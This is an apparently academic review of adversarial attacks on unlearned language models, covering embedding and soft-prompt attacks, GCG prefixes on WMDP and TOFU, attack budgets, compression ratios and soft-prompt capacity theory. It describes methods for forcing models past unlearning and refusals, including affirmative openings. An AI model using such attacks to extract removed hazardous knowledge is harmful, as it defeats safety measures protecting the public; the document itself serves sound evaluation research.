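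Schwinn and colleagues did not attack a never-trained model or report a score for one. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports scores for such a model on the same 1% split, without attacks. It uses ROUGE-L, which counts shared words only if they appear in the same order.

| Llama 2 7B on the two forgotten authors | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, no attack | ROUGE-1 | 0.28 |
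| Gradient ascent, embedding attack | ROUGE-1 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Gradient difference, no attack | ROUGE-1 | 0.26 |
| Gradient difference, embedding attack | ROUGE-1 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Never-trained model, no attack | ROUGE-L | 0.38 |
| Original model, no attack | ROUGE-L | 0.93 |

For the same replies, ROUGE-1 can't be lower than ROUGE-L if both are computed as the same kind of proportion. The model that was never trained on these authors would therefore have a ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.38, higher than either unlearned model's score before the attack. About the first 0.10 of the rise would only bring the unlearned models up to that level. Recovered facts could explain at most the remaining 0.11 to 0.16, and part of that could come from scoring many replies for each question.

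This estimate is rough because the two papers trained their models separately. Without any attack, the gradient ascent model in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* scored 0.44, while the one from Schwinn and colleagues scored 0.28. Either Schwinn and colleagues' unlearning did more damage or their scoring was stricter. If their scoring was stricter, the never-trained model's 0.38 would be too high a baseline for their results.

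A model never trained on the forgotten authors can score so well because it learned how TOFU answers are worded from the other authors. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports similar figures for two newer Llama models. Versions never trained on the forgotten authors had ROUGE-L scores between 0.37 and 0.40, while versions trained on them scored between 0.93 and 0.99.

One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The original model answers in 22 words. The first 19 restate the question, and the last three are the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A reply with the same 19 words and a wrong name would match 86% of the answer, while the correct name alone would match only 14%. Gradient ascent can damage a model's way of answering as well as its facts, so an attack could raise the score by restoring complete sentences in the usual TOFU style without recovering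 any names. The score could also be low for short replies that give the correct name, which "Sure, the answer is" might encourage.

Checking the facts in the replies would help separate these possibilities. *Revisiting the Past* has GPT-4o compare each reply with the correct answer, a never-trained model's answer and several wrong answers, then choose the one whose facts best match the reply's. In a manual check of 200 replies, GPT-4o chose the same answer as a human evaluator 96% of the time.

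An evaluator should run the same attack on a never-trained model. If its score also rose to about 0.5, the gains on the unlearned models would not be evidence that those models had kept any facts about the authors.

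## Attack budgets in steps, attempts and bits

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's effort, which differs enormously between the attacks on Harry Potter and WMDP. A failed search is better evidence that the model lost the knowledge the larger the search was. But a successful search is better evidence that the model kept the knowledge if the attacker used a short input, few attempts and little prior knowledge, since the attacker then had less opportunity to supply the answer.

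### What the attacks used

A researcher who reports an attack should therefore state the number of optimization steps, the hardware time, the length of the adversarial input, the number of replies scored for each question, and what the attacker knew beforehand.

Step counts alone are a poor measure of an attack's budget. One step of GCG tests 512 candidate strings, so the 500 steps in Zou and colleagues' main experiments test 256,000. A step of the embedding attack makes a single update. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked safety-trained chatbots with a separate input for each request, they got the affirmative opening after nine steps on average, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches. On the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues probably spent more time scoring than optimizing, because they generated 100 tokens after each of 100 steps.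 One individual attack therefore involved 100 updates and 10,000 generated tokens.

Hardware time is easier to compare, though it depends on the model and the chip. The failed GCG run on the unlearned Yi-34B took about ten seconds per step on an A100. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text. For a model with fewer than 7 billion weights, this takes a few minutes to about ten hours per text on one RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. Larger models take about as long on four of these cards.

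| Attack | Search | Adversarial input | Replies scored per question | Knowledge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Yi-34B | 2,500 steps, over 7 hours | 20 tokens | 1 | The question and an opening phrase |
| Enhanced GCG, Łucki and colleagues | 1,500 steps in Dang and colleagues' later run | At least 100 tokens | 1 letter | Six questions and the original model |
| Embedding attack, Schwinn and colleagues | 100 steps | 1, 5 or 20 soft tokens | 100, or 3,200 with all layers | The question and an opening phrase |
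| Repeated sampling, Schwinn and colleagues | None | None | 100 | The answer key, to choose a temperature |
| Short suffixes on WMDP, Feng and colleagues | 200 steps for a letter, 350 for a written answer | Up to 5 or 20 tokens | 1 | The question and its answer |
| Shortest prompt, Schwarzschild and colleagues | 200 steps at first, more for longer prompts | As short as possible | 1 for each prompt tried | The full text |

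The last column largely determines who could carry out each attack. Łucki and colleagues state that enhanced GCG needs the original model but not the forget set, since an attacker could optimize on any questions that the unlearned model refuses. They also needed the answer key to choose their six questions. Anyone who can enter text into the model can use the finished prefix, and one search covers all 1,273 biology questions.

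Feng and colleagues used enough steps and tokens that adding more would have produced few extra successes. This makes their failures more informative than those of a search that stopped while its success rate was still rising. It also took a lot of compute. They report about 800 GPU-hours for what appear to be these experiments, or roughly 13 GPU-minutes per search across four models, three subjects, 100 questions and three ways of scoring.

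### A hundred attempts per question

If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each of $m$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one correct answer is

$$P=1-(1-p)^m.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $m=100$, this is 63%, so a question the model would nearly always get wrong on a single attempt is more likely than not to count as answered.

This matters for the main comparison on Harry Potter, which compares the attack's 30.9% (17 of 55 questions) over 100 scored steps with the original model's 34.5% (19 questions) on single replies. Nobody has measured how the original model would score with 100 attempts per question. If it had a 1% chance per attempt on each of the 36 questions it missed, 100 attempts would add about 23 correct answers, for a total of 42, or 76%.

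Schwinn and colleagues measured what repeated attempts achieve on the unlearned model without optimized input. They sampled 100 replies per question, choosing each token at random from the ten most likely ones. The temperature setting controls how evenly the choice is spread. At a low temperature, the model almost always writes its most likely token, so the 100 replies are nearly the same. At a very high temperature, all ten tokens are about equally likely and the text becomes incoherent. The model answered 4 questions at a temperature of 0.1, 7 at 0.5, 13 at 1 and only 5 at 10. The best result was 27.8% at a temperature of 2, which must mean about 15 questions, although 15 of 55 is 27.3%.

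Plain sampling therefore came within about two questions of the best embedding attack, a difference too small in a set of 55 to show that the optimization helped. Schwinn and colleagues chose the best-scoring of several temperatures, which slightly favors sampling, but the attack's score of 17 is also the best of several configurations.

The attack looks better relative to sampling when fewer attempts are allowed. On average, 3.6% of sampled replies were correct, compared with 9.7% of the attacked replies that began with the intended opening. With one attempt per question, these rates would give about two correct answers for sampling and five for the attack. This is closer to the situation of someone without an answer key. But part of the advantage may come from the opening phrase, which the attacked model had in its text and the sampled model apparently did not.

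Success rates also varied widely between questions. If every question had a 3.6% chance of a correct reply per attempt, a hundred attempts would answer 97% of them. Only 27.8% were answered, so the correct replies must have been concentrated on a few questions. A rate of 3.6% means about 200 correct replies out of 5,500, or roughly 13 for each of the 15 questions answered. A hundred failures on each of the other 40 questions don't prove that the model had lost the answers, because an answer with a 3% chance per attempt would still fail to appear in a hundred attempts about 5% of the time.

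Together, the embedding attack and sampling answered 21 of the 55 questions (38.2%). Schwinn and colleagues point out that this is above the original model's one-shot score. An unlearned model is unlikely to know more about Harry Potter than the model it came from, so the extra attempts better explain the extra answers. Schwinn and colleagues do not say how many attempts the combination used. If they pooled the answers from both methods, 11 questions were answered by both, 6 only by the attack and 4 only by sampling.

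The soft tokens change so little from one optimization step to the next that neighboring steps will often produce the same reply. The formula above assumes independent attempts, so it overstates the benefit of scoring every step. Plotting the share of questions answered after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, for both the original and the unlearned model, would make the comparison fair without assuming independence.

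### How many answers fit in a prefix

More attempts give a model more chances to produce an answer it already has, or to guess one. A long optimized input raises a different possibility, that the attacker put the answers into the input. Feng and colleagues estimated whether enhanced GCG's 100-token prefix has room for them. Each token is one of about 32,000, so it can hold $\log_2 32{,}000\approx 15$ bits, and the prefix can hold

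$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

The correct letter for a question with four options takes $\log_2 4=2$ bits. For an accuracy of about 55% on about 1,300 biology questions, they calculate

$$1{,}300\times 2\times 0.55=1{,}430\ \text{bits}.$$

The two totals are close, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix may already contain enough information to produce the correct answers. The true capacity could be larger, since Łucki and colleagues set 100 tokens as a minimum. Soft tokens have even more capacity.

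The figure of 1,430 bits overestimates what the answers require. If a prefix stored the correct letter for 55% of the questions, the model would guess the rest and get a quarter of those right, for a total accuracy of 66%. Reaching 54%, about the accuracy that Łucki and colleagues measured, would require storing the letters for 39% of the questions, or about 980 bits.

A cleverer code needs still less. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest bits that can describe a long message if some share $D$ of its symbols may be wrong. For four equally common letters, the minimum per letter is

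$$R(D)=\log_2 4-H(D)-D\log_2 3,\qquad H(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

An accuracy of 54% allows errors on 46% of the questions, so $D=0.46$ and

$$R(0.46)=2-0.995-0.729=0.276\ \text{bits per question}.$$

For 1,273 questions, the total is about 350 bits, which would fit in 24 tokens. The saving is large because the code can place its errors wherever they save the most bits, whereas storing exact letters for some questions and nothing for the others uses more bits than necessary to make some answers certain. The calculation assumes that the model has no information about the questions.

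So the prefix could hold the answers more than four times over, and Feng and colleagues' point about capacity is stronger than their figures suggest. But the information about the answers also had to come from somewhere. The search optimized the prefix on six questions, whose correct letters amount to $6\times 2=12$ bits. If Łucki and colleagues then chose the best of 24 prefixes by its score on the whole test, that choice could add at most $\log_2 24\approx 4.6$ bits. The total would then be at most about 16.6 bits, far short of 350.

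The 12 bits don't include all the information available to the search, which also matched the original model's activations. Those activations could carry much more information, and the original model's weights contain answers to many of the other questions. However, the search ran that model only on the six questions, and nothing in its loss rewarded a prefix for encoding answers to the rest. The prefix has enough capacity to hold answers to the 1,267 questions it was never tested on, but this doesn't show that the search put them there. The search is very unlikely to have done so by accident in a form the unlearned model could read.

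### A prefix optimized on an overfitted model

Feng and colleagues support their estimate with the prefix they optimized on seven questions and an overfitted copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The copy's weights contained all or much of the answer key to the biology test. The prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

If the prefix injected those answers, it must have carried about 250 bits to produce the rise in score, by the rate-distortion formula, assuming the ordinary model knew no more than its first score showed. The answer letters for seven questions amount to 14 bits. The rest could have come only from the overfitted weights, through gradients and activations computed on those seven questions.

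The other explanation is better elicitation, meaning that the prefix only helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. For example, a small model may favor one answer letter, and seven questions would be enough to find a prefix that corrects this.

Feng and colleagues did not optimize a prefix on the ordinary Llama, which has not learned the answer key, using the same seven questions and budget. If that prefix also raised accuracy to about 54%, overfitting would have contributed nothing. A more direct control would be to overfit the copy on only half of the biology test. The ordinary model's accuracy should then rise mainly on that half if the prefix injects answers, and equally on both halves if it improves elicitation.

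The Enhanced GCG search compares the activations of two models, but Feng and colleagues name only the overfitted one. If the ordinary Llama was the second, the search optimized the prefix partly for the model they later tested it on, which would make a gain less surprising.

Even if better elicitation produced the whole 14-point gain, that would only roughly indicate how much it contributed to the RMU model's 24-point gain, because Zephyr-7B is a larger model and may have less trouble with the multiple-choice format.

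### The adversarial compression ratio

Instead of asking whether an input has room for the answer, an auditor can look for an input that is too short to contain it. Schwarzschild and colleagues turn this into a test of memorization, using the ratio that Ghosal and colleagues later measured on their own Harry Potter model. For a model $M$ and a text $y$, the adversarial compression ratio is

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

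where $|\cdot|$ counts tokens and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model write exactly $y$ when it always picks its most likely next token. A text of 20 tokens that a 4-token prompt can produce has a ratio of 5. They count a text as memorized if its ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text.

MiniPrompt starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the model writes the target text exactly, the next search uses one token fewer. If not, it uses five more tokens and 20% more steps. The procedure stops when it reaches a length that has already failed or worked. It may miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

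Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, whose training data are public. With Pythia-1.4B, 47 of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1. Some Wikipedia sentences from the training data did too, but random token strings and sentences from news articles published after training never did. When they replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients, the prompts were slightly longer but the pattern was the same. Better gradients on familiar text therefore probably don't explain the result, though this may not hold for RMU, which they did not test.

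The result for random strings was almost guaranteed. There are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are prompts one token shorter, and each prompt produces only one output, so hardly any random string can have a shorter prompt. The news sentences are a more demanding test. If a language model needs about four bits per token to encode ordinary news, and a prompt token can hold 15 or 16 bits, a prompt about a quarter as long as the sentence could in principle be enough. However, the search never found a prompt even one token shorter than the sentence.

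For text that the model has not memorized, the prompts that GCG finds seem to carry much less information than their tokens could hold. In practice, a 100-token prefix may therefore deliver only a fraction of the estimated 1,500 bits, though the two tasks differ too much for an exact figure.

A text can have a high ratio without being memorized. For example, a short instruction can make a chatbot count to 1,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues exclude such texts from the main use of their definition, which is copyright. When they set a stricter threshold by comparing each ratio with the one achieved by SMAZ, a general program for compressing short texts, far fewer texts counted as memorized.

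A low ratio proves even less, because the test checks for exact wording, and a model could lose the wording of an unlearned passage but keep every fact in it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotations, the share with a ratio above 1 fell from 47% to 11%.

### What the ratio found after unlearning

Schwarzschild and colleagues first tried the test on a model from which nothing had been removed. They told Llama 2's chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused when asked for one. Two optimized tokens were enough to make the model write a particular quotation without that instruction, and nearly as few were enough with it. The weights were the same in both cases, so a test of what they store should give similar results.

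On TOFU, they trained Phi-1.5 on all the invented authors and used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of the data. After 16 unlearning steps, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, yet a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. At 20 steps, it wrote fluent but incorrect answers, such as calling one author's father an environmental scientist instead of a real estate agent. Someone who tested the model only by asking it the questions would have concluded too early that it had forgotten the answers.

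For the Harry Potter model of Eldan and Russinovich, they report a success rate of 57% before unlearning and 50% after it. The main text describes this rate as the share of responses that an attack could elicit without using the true answer, but the plot's caption describes it as the share of Harry Potter texts that are compressible, which would mean that the search had the text as its target. In either case, the original and unlearned models faced the same kind of search, a comparison that the 30.9% and 34.5% figures lack. By this measure, unlearning changed very little. The paper gives no error bars, so the seven-point drop might be a small real effect or chance.

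The only successful example printed in the paper is Dumbledore's line about choices and abilities. Many websites quote that line, so the model may not have learned it from the novels. The prompt's few tokens also included the name Harry Potter, so they were not meaningless.

Two of their other checks need no optimized input. In the first, they asked the unlearned model in Russian who Dumbledore and Severus Snape were, and it answered correctly. In the second, they computed the model's loss on true and false answers to questions about the books. Unlearning had raised the loss on the true answers, but it was still clearly lower than on the false ones. Since both checks reveal knowledge of the books without an attack, an attack can't have supplied that knowledge.

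On WMDP, Feng and colleagues measured a median ratio for written biology answers of 2.50 in the original Zephyr-7B, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. By the usual threshold of 1, more than half of the answers would count as memorized in all three models. The threshold may not keep its original meaning here, because the short suffix came after the question, which itself narrows down the answer. A two-token suffix might only have to select one of a few plausible five-token answers, in which case only the difference between the models is informative.

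### Disclosing an injection budget

Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a measure of how much information an attack can add to the model, then disclose a fixed limit, or injection budget, that every attack must stay within. The researchers describe their own measures as heuristic and leave open which one to adopt. They also recommend tests such as the compression ratio, which set a high bar for showing that a text is memorized. If a text meets that bar after unlearning, then unlearning has failed, but if it does not, the result is inconclusive.

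A limit on capacity alone would make some comparisons between attacks unfair. Enhanced GCG would use about 1,500 bits even though its six questions revealed only 12 bits of answer letters. An attack that targets the full answer to one question with a ten-token suffix might stay within 150 bits yet contain the whole answer. The budget should therefore list separately how much information the input can hold and how much information the search obtained about the answers being scored.

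Attempts should count toward the same budget, because someone who uses an answer key to pick the one correct reply out of $m$ can supply up to $\log_2 m$ bits about that question. This limit is 6.6 bits for 100 attempts and 11.6 bits for the 3,200 sequences in the embedding attack on all layers.

Access to the original model is harder to express in bits. Its weights may hold every answer on the test, but how much of that information reaches the input depends on the questions and the loss used in the search. An evaluator can at least report which questions the search ran on the original model and score only the others.

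## Soft prompts can produce text the model never learned

An ordinary token holds about 15 bits, while a soft token in Llama 2 consists of 4,096 numbers that take up 65,536 bits at the usual precision of 16 bits each. If a model can use even a small part of that, an attacker who already knows an answer can write it into the soft token and have the model recite it, whether or not the weights ever stored it. Chen and colleagues did this successfully with unlearned models, with models that had never seen the data, and with strings of random characters.

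### Forcing answers about invented authors

Chen and colleagues set the attack up as an audit. The auditor knows the forgotten answers and has both the original and the unlearned model. For each question, the auditor optimizes soft tokens until each model outputs the known answer, and records how many tokens this took. If the unlearned model needs more tokens than the original, the unlearning has made the answer harder to extract and counts as effective.

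The soft tokens come after the question and start as the embeddings of randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The search runs for up to 3,000 steps. If it fails, the auditor doubles the number of soft tokens, up to 16, and tries again. Chen and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times for each question.

For TOFU, they used the split that removes 20 of the 200 invented authors, and seven unlearning methods. They also attacked the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 as Meta had published them, before any training on TOFU. The average numbers of soft tokens were:

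| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Original model, trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Knowledge distillation | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| NPO with knowledge distillation | 3.23 | 3.24 |

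The first two rows matter most. Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so the published model can't have learned anything about these authors. Soft tokens still made it write the answers, with almost the same effort as for the model trained on them. With Llama 3, the never-trained model was slightly easier to attack than the trained one. That comparison is a little less certain because Llama 3 came out after TOFU, and its training data might have included some of it.

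When Chen and colleagues raised the search limit from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The number of soft tokens needed therefore depends heavily on how long the search can run. When an answer took 16 soft tokens under the lower limit, the extra tokens only made a solution easier to find in fewer steps.

The Harry Potter results are similar but harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used passages published alongside Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned Llama 2, plus 20 trivia prompts with completions that Llama 2's chat version had generated. The unlearned model needed 4.63 soft tokens on average with plain prompts, 6.50 when a blank line followed the prompt, and 4.12 in the chat format. Llama 3, without any unlearning, needed 5.61. Without three difficult prompts that raised these averages, the unlearned model needed 4.05, 4.60 and 1.61.

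Chen and colleagues left out the original Llama 2 because it had generated the data, so there is no figure from before the unlearning. They also had no model that had never learned the material, since Llama 3 was certainly trained on text about Harry Potter. The experiment shows that the attack works on this unlearned model and that the prompt format affects how much effort it takes, but only the TOFU results show the attack producing facts that a model never learned.

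### What the t-tests can show

Chen and colleagues compared the models in pairs with Welch's t-test, a test of whether two averages differ by more than random variation would explain. No pair differed significantly at the usual 5% level. On TOFU, the lowest p-value was 0.509, for the original Llama 2 against the version trained to reply "I don't know". They correctly conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that unlearning made the answers harder to elicit, but a weak test can also miss a real difference.

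The published figures allow a rough check. The two averages are 2.95 and 3.40, with standard deviations of 3.35 and 3.20. With $n$ observations for each model, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{3.40-2.95}{\sqrt{(3.20^2+3.35^2)/n}}\approx 0.097\sqrt{n}.$$

The paper does not state the sample size, but a p-value of 0.509 corresponds to a $t$ of about 0.66, so $n$ must have been about 47. The forget set has 400 questions about the 20 authors, so the test seems to have covered only a small part of it.

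With 47 observations for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +1.8 soft tokens. The unlearning could have increased the number of soft tokens the attack needs by 60%, or reduced it by 30%, and the test would probably not have detected the change. If the same averages had come from five runs on each of the 400 questions, with every run counted as a separate observation, $t$ would have been 4.3 and the difference clearly significant. That calculation overstates the evidence, because runs on the same question are not independent, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the sample.

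Welch's test also treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although all the models were presumably tested on the same questions. Some answers are harder to force than others in any model, and this variation can hide a small difference between models. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, would remove much of this variation.

The number of soft tokens is a coarse measure too. Doubling from one to 16 allows only five results: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An answer that takes 100 steps with one soft token scores 1, as does one that takes 2,900, but one that would have taken 3,001 scores at least 2. In a sample of 47, moving a single answer from 8 to 16 raises the average by 0.17, which is more than the difference between the Llama 2 never trained on TOFU and the one trained on it.

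A larger sample and a finer measure might well find real differences between these models, but those differences would be difficult to use in an audit. The never-trained Llama 2 has no knowledge of the authors, so a perfectly unlearned model should score about 3.07. The model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 3.40. The answers can't be more absent from it than from a model that never had them, so the higher score more likely reflects the difficulty of overcoming its trained refusals. A high score could therefore come from suppression as easily as from removal.

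Chen and colleagues also looked for traces of training in the soft tokens themselves. They took the soft tokens from all the successful single-token attacks on TOFU and trained a classifier to tell those optimized on the never-trained model from those optimized on the original. The classifier could fit its training examples, but it could not decisively sort the soft tokens from the unlearned models into either group. A better classifier might still find a difference. It is also unclear how the unlearned models should have been labeled. Chen and colleagues labeled them all as trained on TOFU, but if an unlearning method had worked perfectly, soft tokens optimized on the resulting model should have resembled those from the never-trained model.

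### Strings of random characters

TOFU answers may still be easy to force because they are ordinary English. A model never trained on TOFU can already predict much of "The author was born in", so the soft token only has to supply a name or a date. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with random strings as the target text, drawing each character uniformly from the 94 visible ASCII characters. The model received only the soft prompt, without a question.

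One soft token was enough to make the model write 150 such characters, and ten produced more than 400. At each length they reported, the attack succeeded on all five strings they tried, though some individual searches failed. They restarted a run with a new random seed if the loss had stopped falling about a quarter of the way through, and no string needed more than ten restarts.

There are about $10^{296}$ different strings of 150 characters, so the chance that a particular one appeared in the training data is negligible. The earlier characters don't help to predict the later ones either. The soft token must therefore have supplied essentially all the information in the string:

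$$150\times\log_2 94\approx 983\ \text{bits}.$$

At 15 bits each, an attacker would need at least 66 ordinary tokens to carry as much.

The result for ten soft tokens is about 2,600 bits, or only 260 per token. Chen and colleagues stopped at ten tokens and 400 characters because the runs took too long, and they say the experiment sets no upper bound. The low figure per token therefore does not mean that additional soft tokens hold less.

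### How much text fits in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity directly in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They were studying text compression rather than unlearning, but the method is nearly the same. For each text, they put one trainable vector in front of it, froze the model's weights, and optimized the vector until the model predicted the text. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly when given the right tokens before each one. This is a little easier than writing the text unaided, where one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

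To separate what the vector supplies from what the model could have predicted anyway, Kuratov and colleagues compare the model's total loss on the text, in bits, with and without the vector:

$$C_H=H_{\text{model}}-H_{\text{model + vector}}.$$

They tried three kinds of text. The first came from old books in Project Gutenberg, which the models had probably seen in training. The second was fan fiction posted online after October 2024, when the models had already been released. The third consisted of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results with a single vector were:

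| Text | Longest text reproduced | Information supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The vector supplied about the same amount of information in each case. Natural text can be twice as long as random words only because the model predicts part of it unaided. Kuratov and colleagues found that a model can reproduce a text if its loss on the text without the vector is below a threshold, in bits, that is fixed for each model. The old books, which the models had probably seen in training, had no clear advantage over the new stories.

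This rule helps explain why the audit on TOFU could not tell the models apart. In the table, Llama-3.1-8B needs about 3 bits per token to produce natural text. At that rate, a model never trained on TOFU would need about 120 bits to produce a 40-token answer from it, while a model that had memorized the answer would need almost none. One soft token can supply more than 4,500 bits, enough for either model to produce the answer. An audit that counts whole soft tokens therefore measures a difference of about 120 bits in units nearly 40 times as large.

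Even 4,866 bits is only about 7% of what the vector's numbers could hold in theory. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors, compared with 512 with one. Chen and colleagues' ten soft tokens could therefore probably have produced far more than 400 characters with a longer search.

Chen and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and expect larger ones to be at least as easy to force. The measurements mostly support this. Within the Llama 3 family, a single vector supplied about 2,100 bits to the 1-billion-weight model, 3,300 to the 3-billion-weight model and 4,900 to the 8-billion-weight model. But size isn't the only factor, since Pythia-2.8B, an older model, produced only 128 tokens, fewer than several models half its size.

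### Why a frozen model can be steered this far

Chen and colleagues explain their result by comparing the attack to prompt tuning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. In prompt tuning, a developer leaves the weights alone and trains a soft prompt on many examples of a task, using the same loss as ordinary training. The attack does this with a single example, adjusting at least 4,096 numbers until the model gives one particular reply to one particular question. The reply is then what the optimization trained the model to produce. By this account, the attacker has fine-tuned the model on the forgotten answer, except that the new information is in the input instead of the weights.

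A mathematical construction shows how the information could get from a vector into text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, consider a model that receives one token and then writes $N$ tokens, always choosing the most likely one. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are only $V$ possible inputs, so the model can produce at most $V$ different texts. If the input is a soft token, they prove that a small transformer exists that can produce all $V^N$ texts. To make it write the tokens numbered $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$, the attacker sets the soft token to

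$$\mathbf{s}=\left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V},\ \dots,\ \frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right).$$

For example, if the vocabulary has ten tokens and the target text is tokens 3, 1, 4, 2, the soft token is $(0.2,\,0,\,0.3,\,0.1)$. At the first position, the model reads the first number and outputs token 3. At the second, it reads the second number and outputs token 1, and so on. The soft token stores the text as a lookup table, and the weights contain only the instructions for reading it.

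Petrov, Torr and Bibi designed these weights by hand, and they point out that real models don't work like this. But they did find some additional capacity in a real model, LLaMA-7B. When they prompted it with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, it produced 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single soft token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search wasn't exhaustive.

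Other theorems concern whole functions, where the output must depend correctly on a further input. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if it receives a suitable prefix. An attention head is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Each vector in the prefix acts as a control point that pulls the output towards a chosen value for nearby inputs. As in the lookup table, the researchers constructed the "pretrained" weights.

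The proof guarantees success only with extremely long prefixes. If the sphere has dimension $m$ and the permitted error is $\epsilon$, the sufficient length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. For $m=8$, the smallest case that the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies this length by about $10^{114}$. Shorter prefixes may work just as well, but the theorem doesn't prove this. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* gives a lower bound for one-layer transformers, showing that the number of soft tokens needed to memorize an arbitrary dataset can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs and the precision required.

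The closest theoretical counterpart to the never-trained Llama 2 is a network with random weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate any sufficiently smooth function on a bounded, curved surface. Since the weights are random, everything specific to the function has to come from the prompt. The approximation depends on the number of soft tokens, their size and the width of the network, and increasing one of these can reduce how much of another is needed.

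These theorems show that a successful soft prompt need not rely on anything the model has learned, but they do not predict how many characters a soft token can make Llama produce. They are mostly about continuous functions, while a language model writes discrete tokens, and *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) lists prompting for discrete functions as an open research question. Attention also can't be the whole explanation, because Kuratov and colleagues found a similar effect in Mamba, a family of language models without attention. A single vector made the Mamba model with 1.4 billion weights reproduce 512 tokens, the same number as for Llama-3.2-1B.

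### Reciting a text is easier than learning a task

The 2023 paper by Petrov and colleagues also proves a limitation. An attention head computes, for each position $i$, a weighted average $\mathbf{t}_i$ of vectors from the rest of the text. If a soft token $\mathbf{s}$ in front of the text receives a share $a_i$ of the attention, the result becomes

$$\mathbf{t}_i'=a_i\,W_V\mathbf{s}+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf{t}_i,$$

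where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix of weights. The soft token dilutes the old result and adds a vector whose direction is the same for every question. It can't make the head pay more attention to one word of the question relative to another.

Their experiments with small transformers illustrate this. They trained one model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Fine-tuning the weights reached 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix stayed at 0%. A second model had learned four tasks and chose among them at random. A prefix could make it perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper model could also combine two skills it had learned, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits, which it had never learned to do.

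So a prefix that can force a model to produce any text may still be unable to teach it a simple skill. Reciting a fixed text doesn't require the model to process the question in a new way, so a constant push in the right direction may be enough. Getting a model to answer many different questions correctly is harder with a soft prompt, and if it succeeds, it is probably relying partly on abilities it already had.

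This limitation does not strictly apply to the attacks on unlearned models. The formula describes a single layer, and later layers can respond to the added vector in more complicated ways. Petrov and colleagues also note that their result does not cover soft prompts placed after the input, where both Chen and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues place theirs. Soft tokens in that position can take in information from the question as they pass through the layers.

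### Audits with and without the answer in the target

Chen and colleagues' experiments show that an audit cannot prove a model remembers the answer to a question by optimizing soft tokens until the model produces that answer. The Llama 2 model that was never trained on TOFU would fail such an audit, even though it has nothing to forget. Using fewer soft tokens would not help much, because a single token has far more capacity than the answer requires.

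A universal soft prompt has the same problem if the auditor tests it on the questions used to optimize it. The answers to the 55 Harry Potter questions are mostly short names. Even at 20 bits each, they would total 1,100 bits, less than a quarter of what Kuratov and colleagues fitted into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B. It is less clear whether a trained model could retrieve a different name from the same soft token for each question. Petrov and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this when each question and answer is one token long, but again with weights built for the purpose.

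The argument doesn't directly apply to Schwinn and colleagues' attack on the Harry Potter model, because the attack's targets left out the answers. Chen and colleagues could force the model to output random strings only because each string was the target. If they had optimized a soft token to produce the first ten characters of a random string, no one would expect the model to continue with the correct eleventh.

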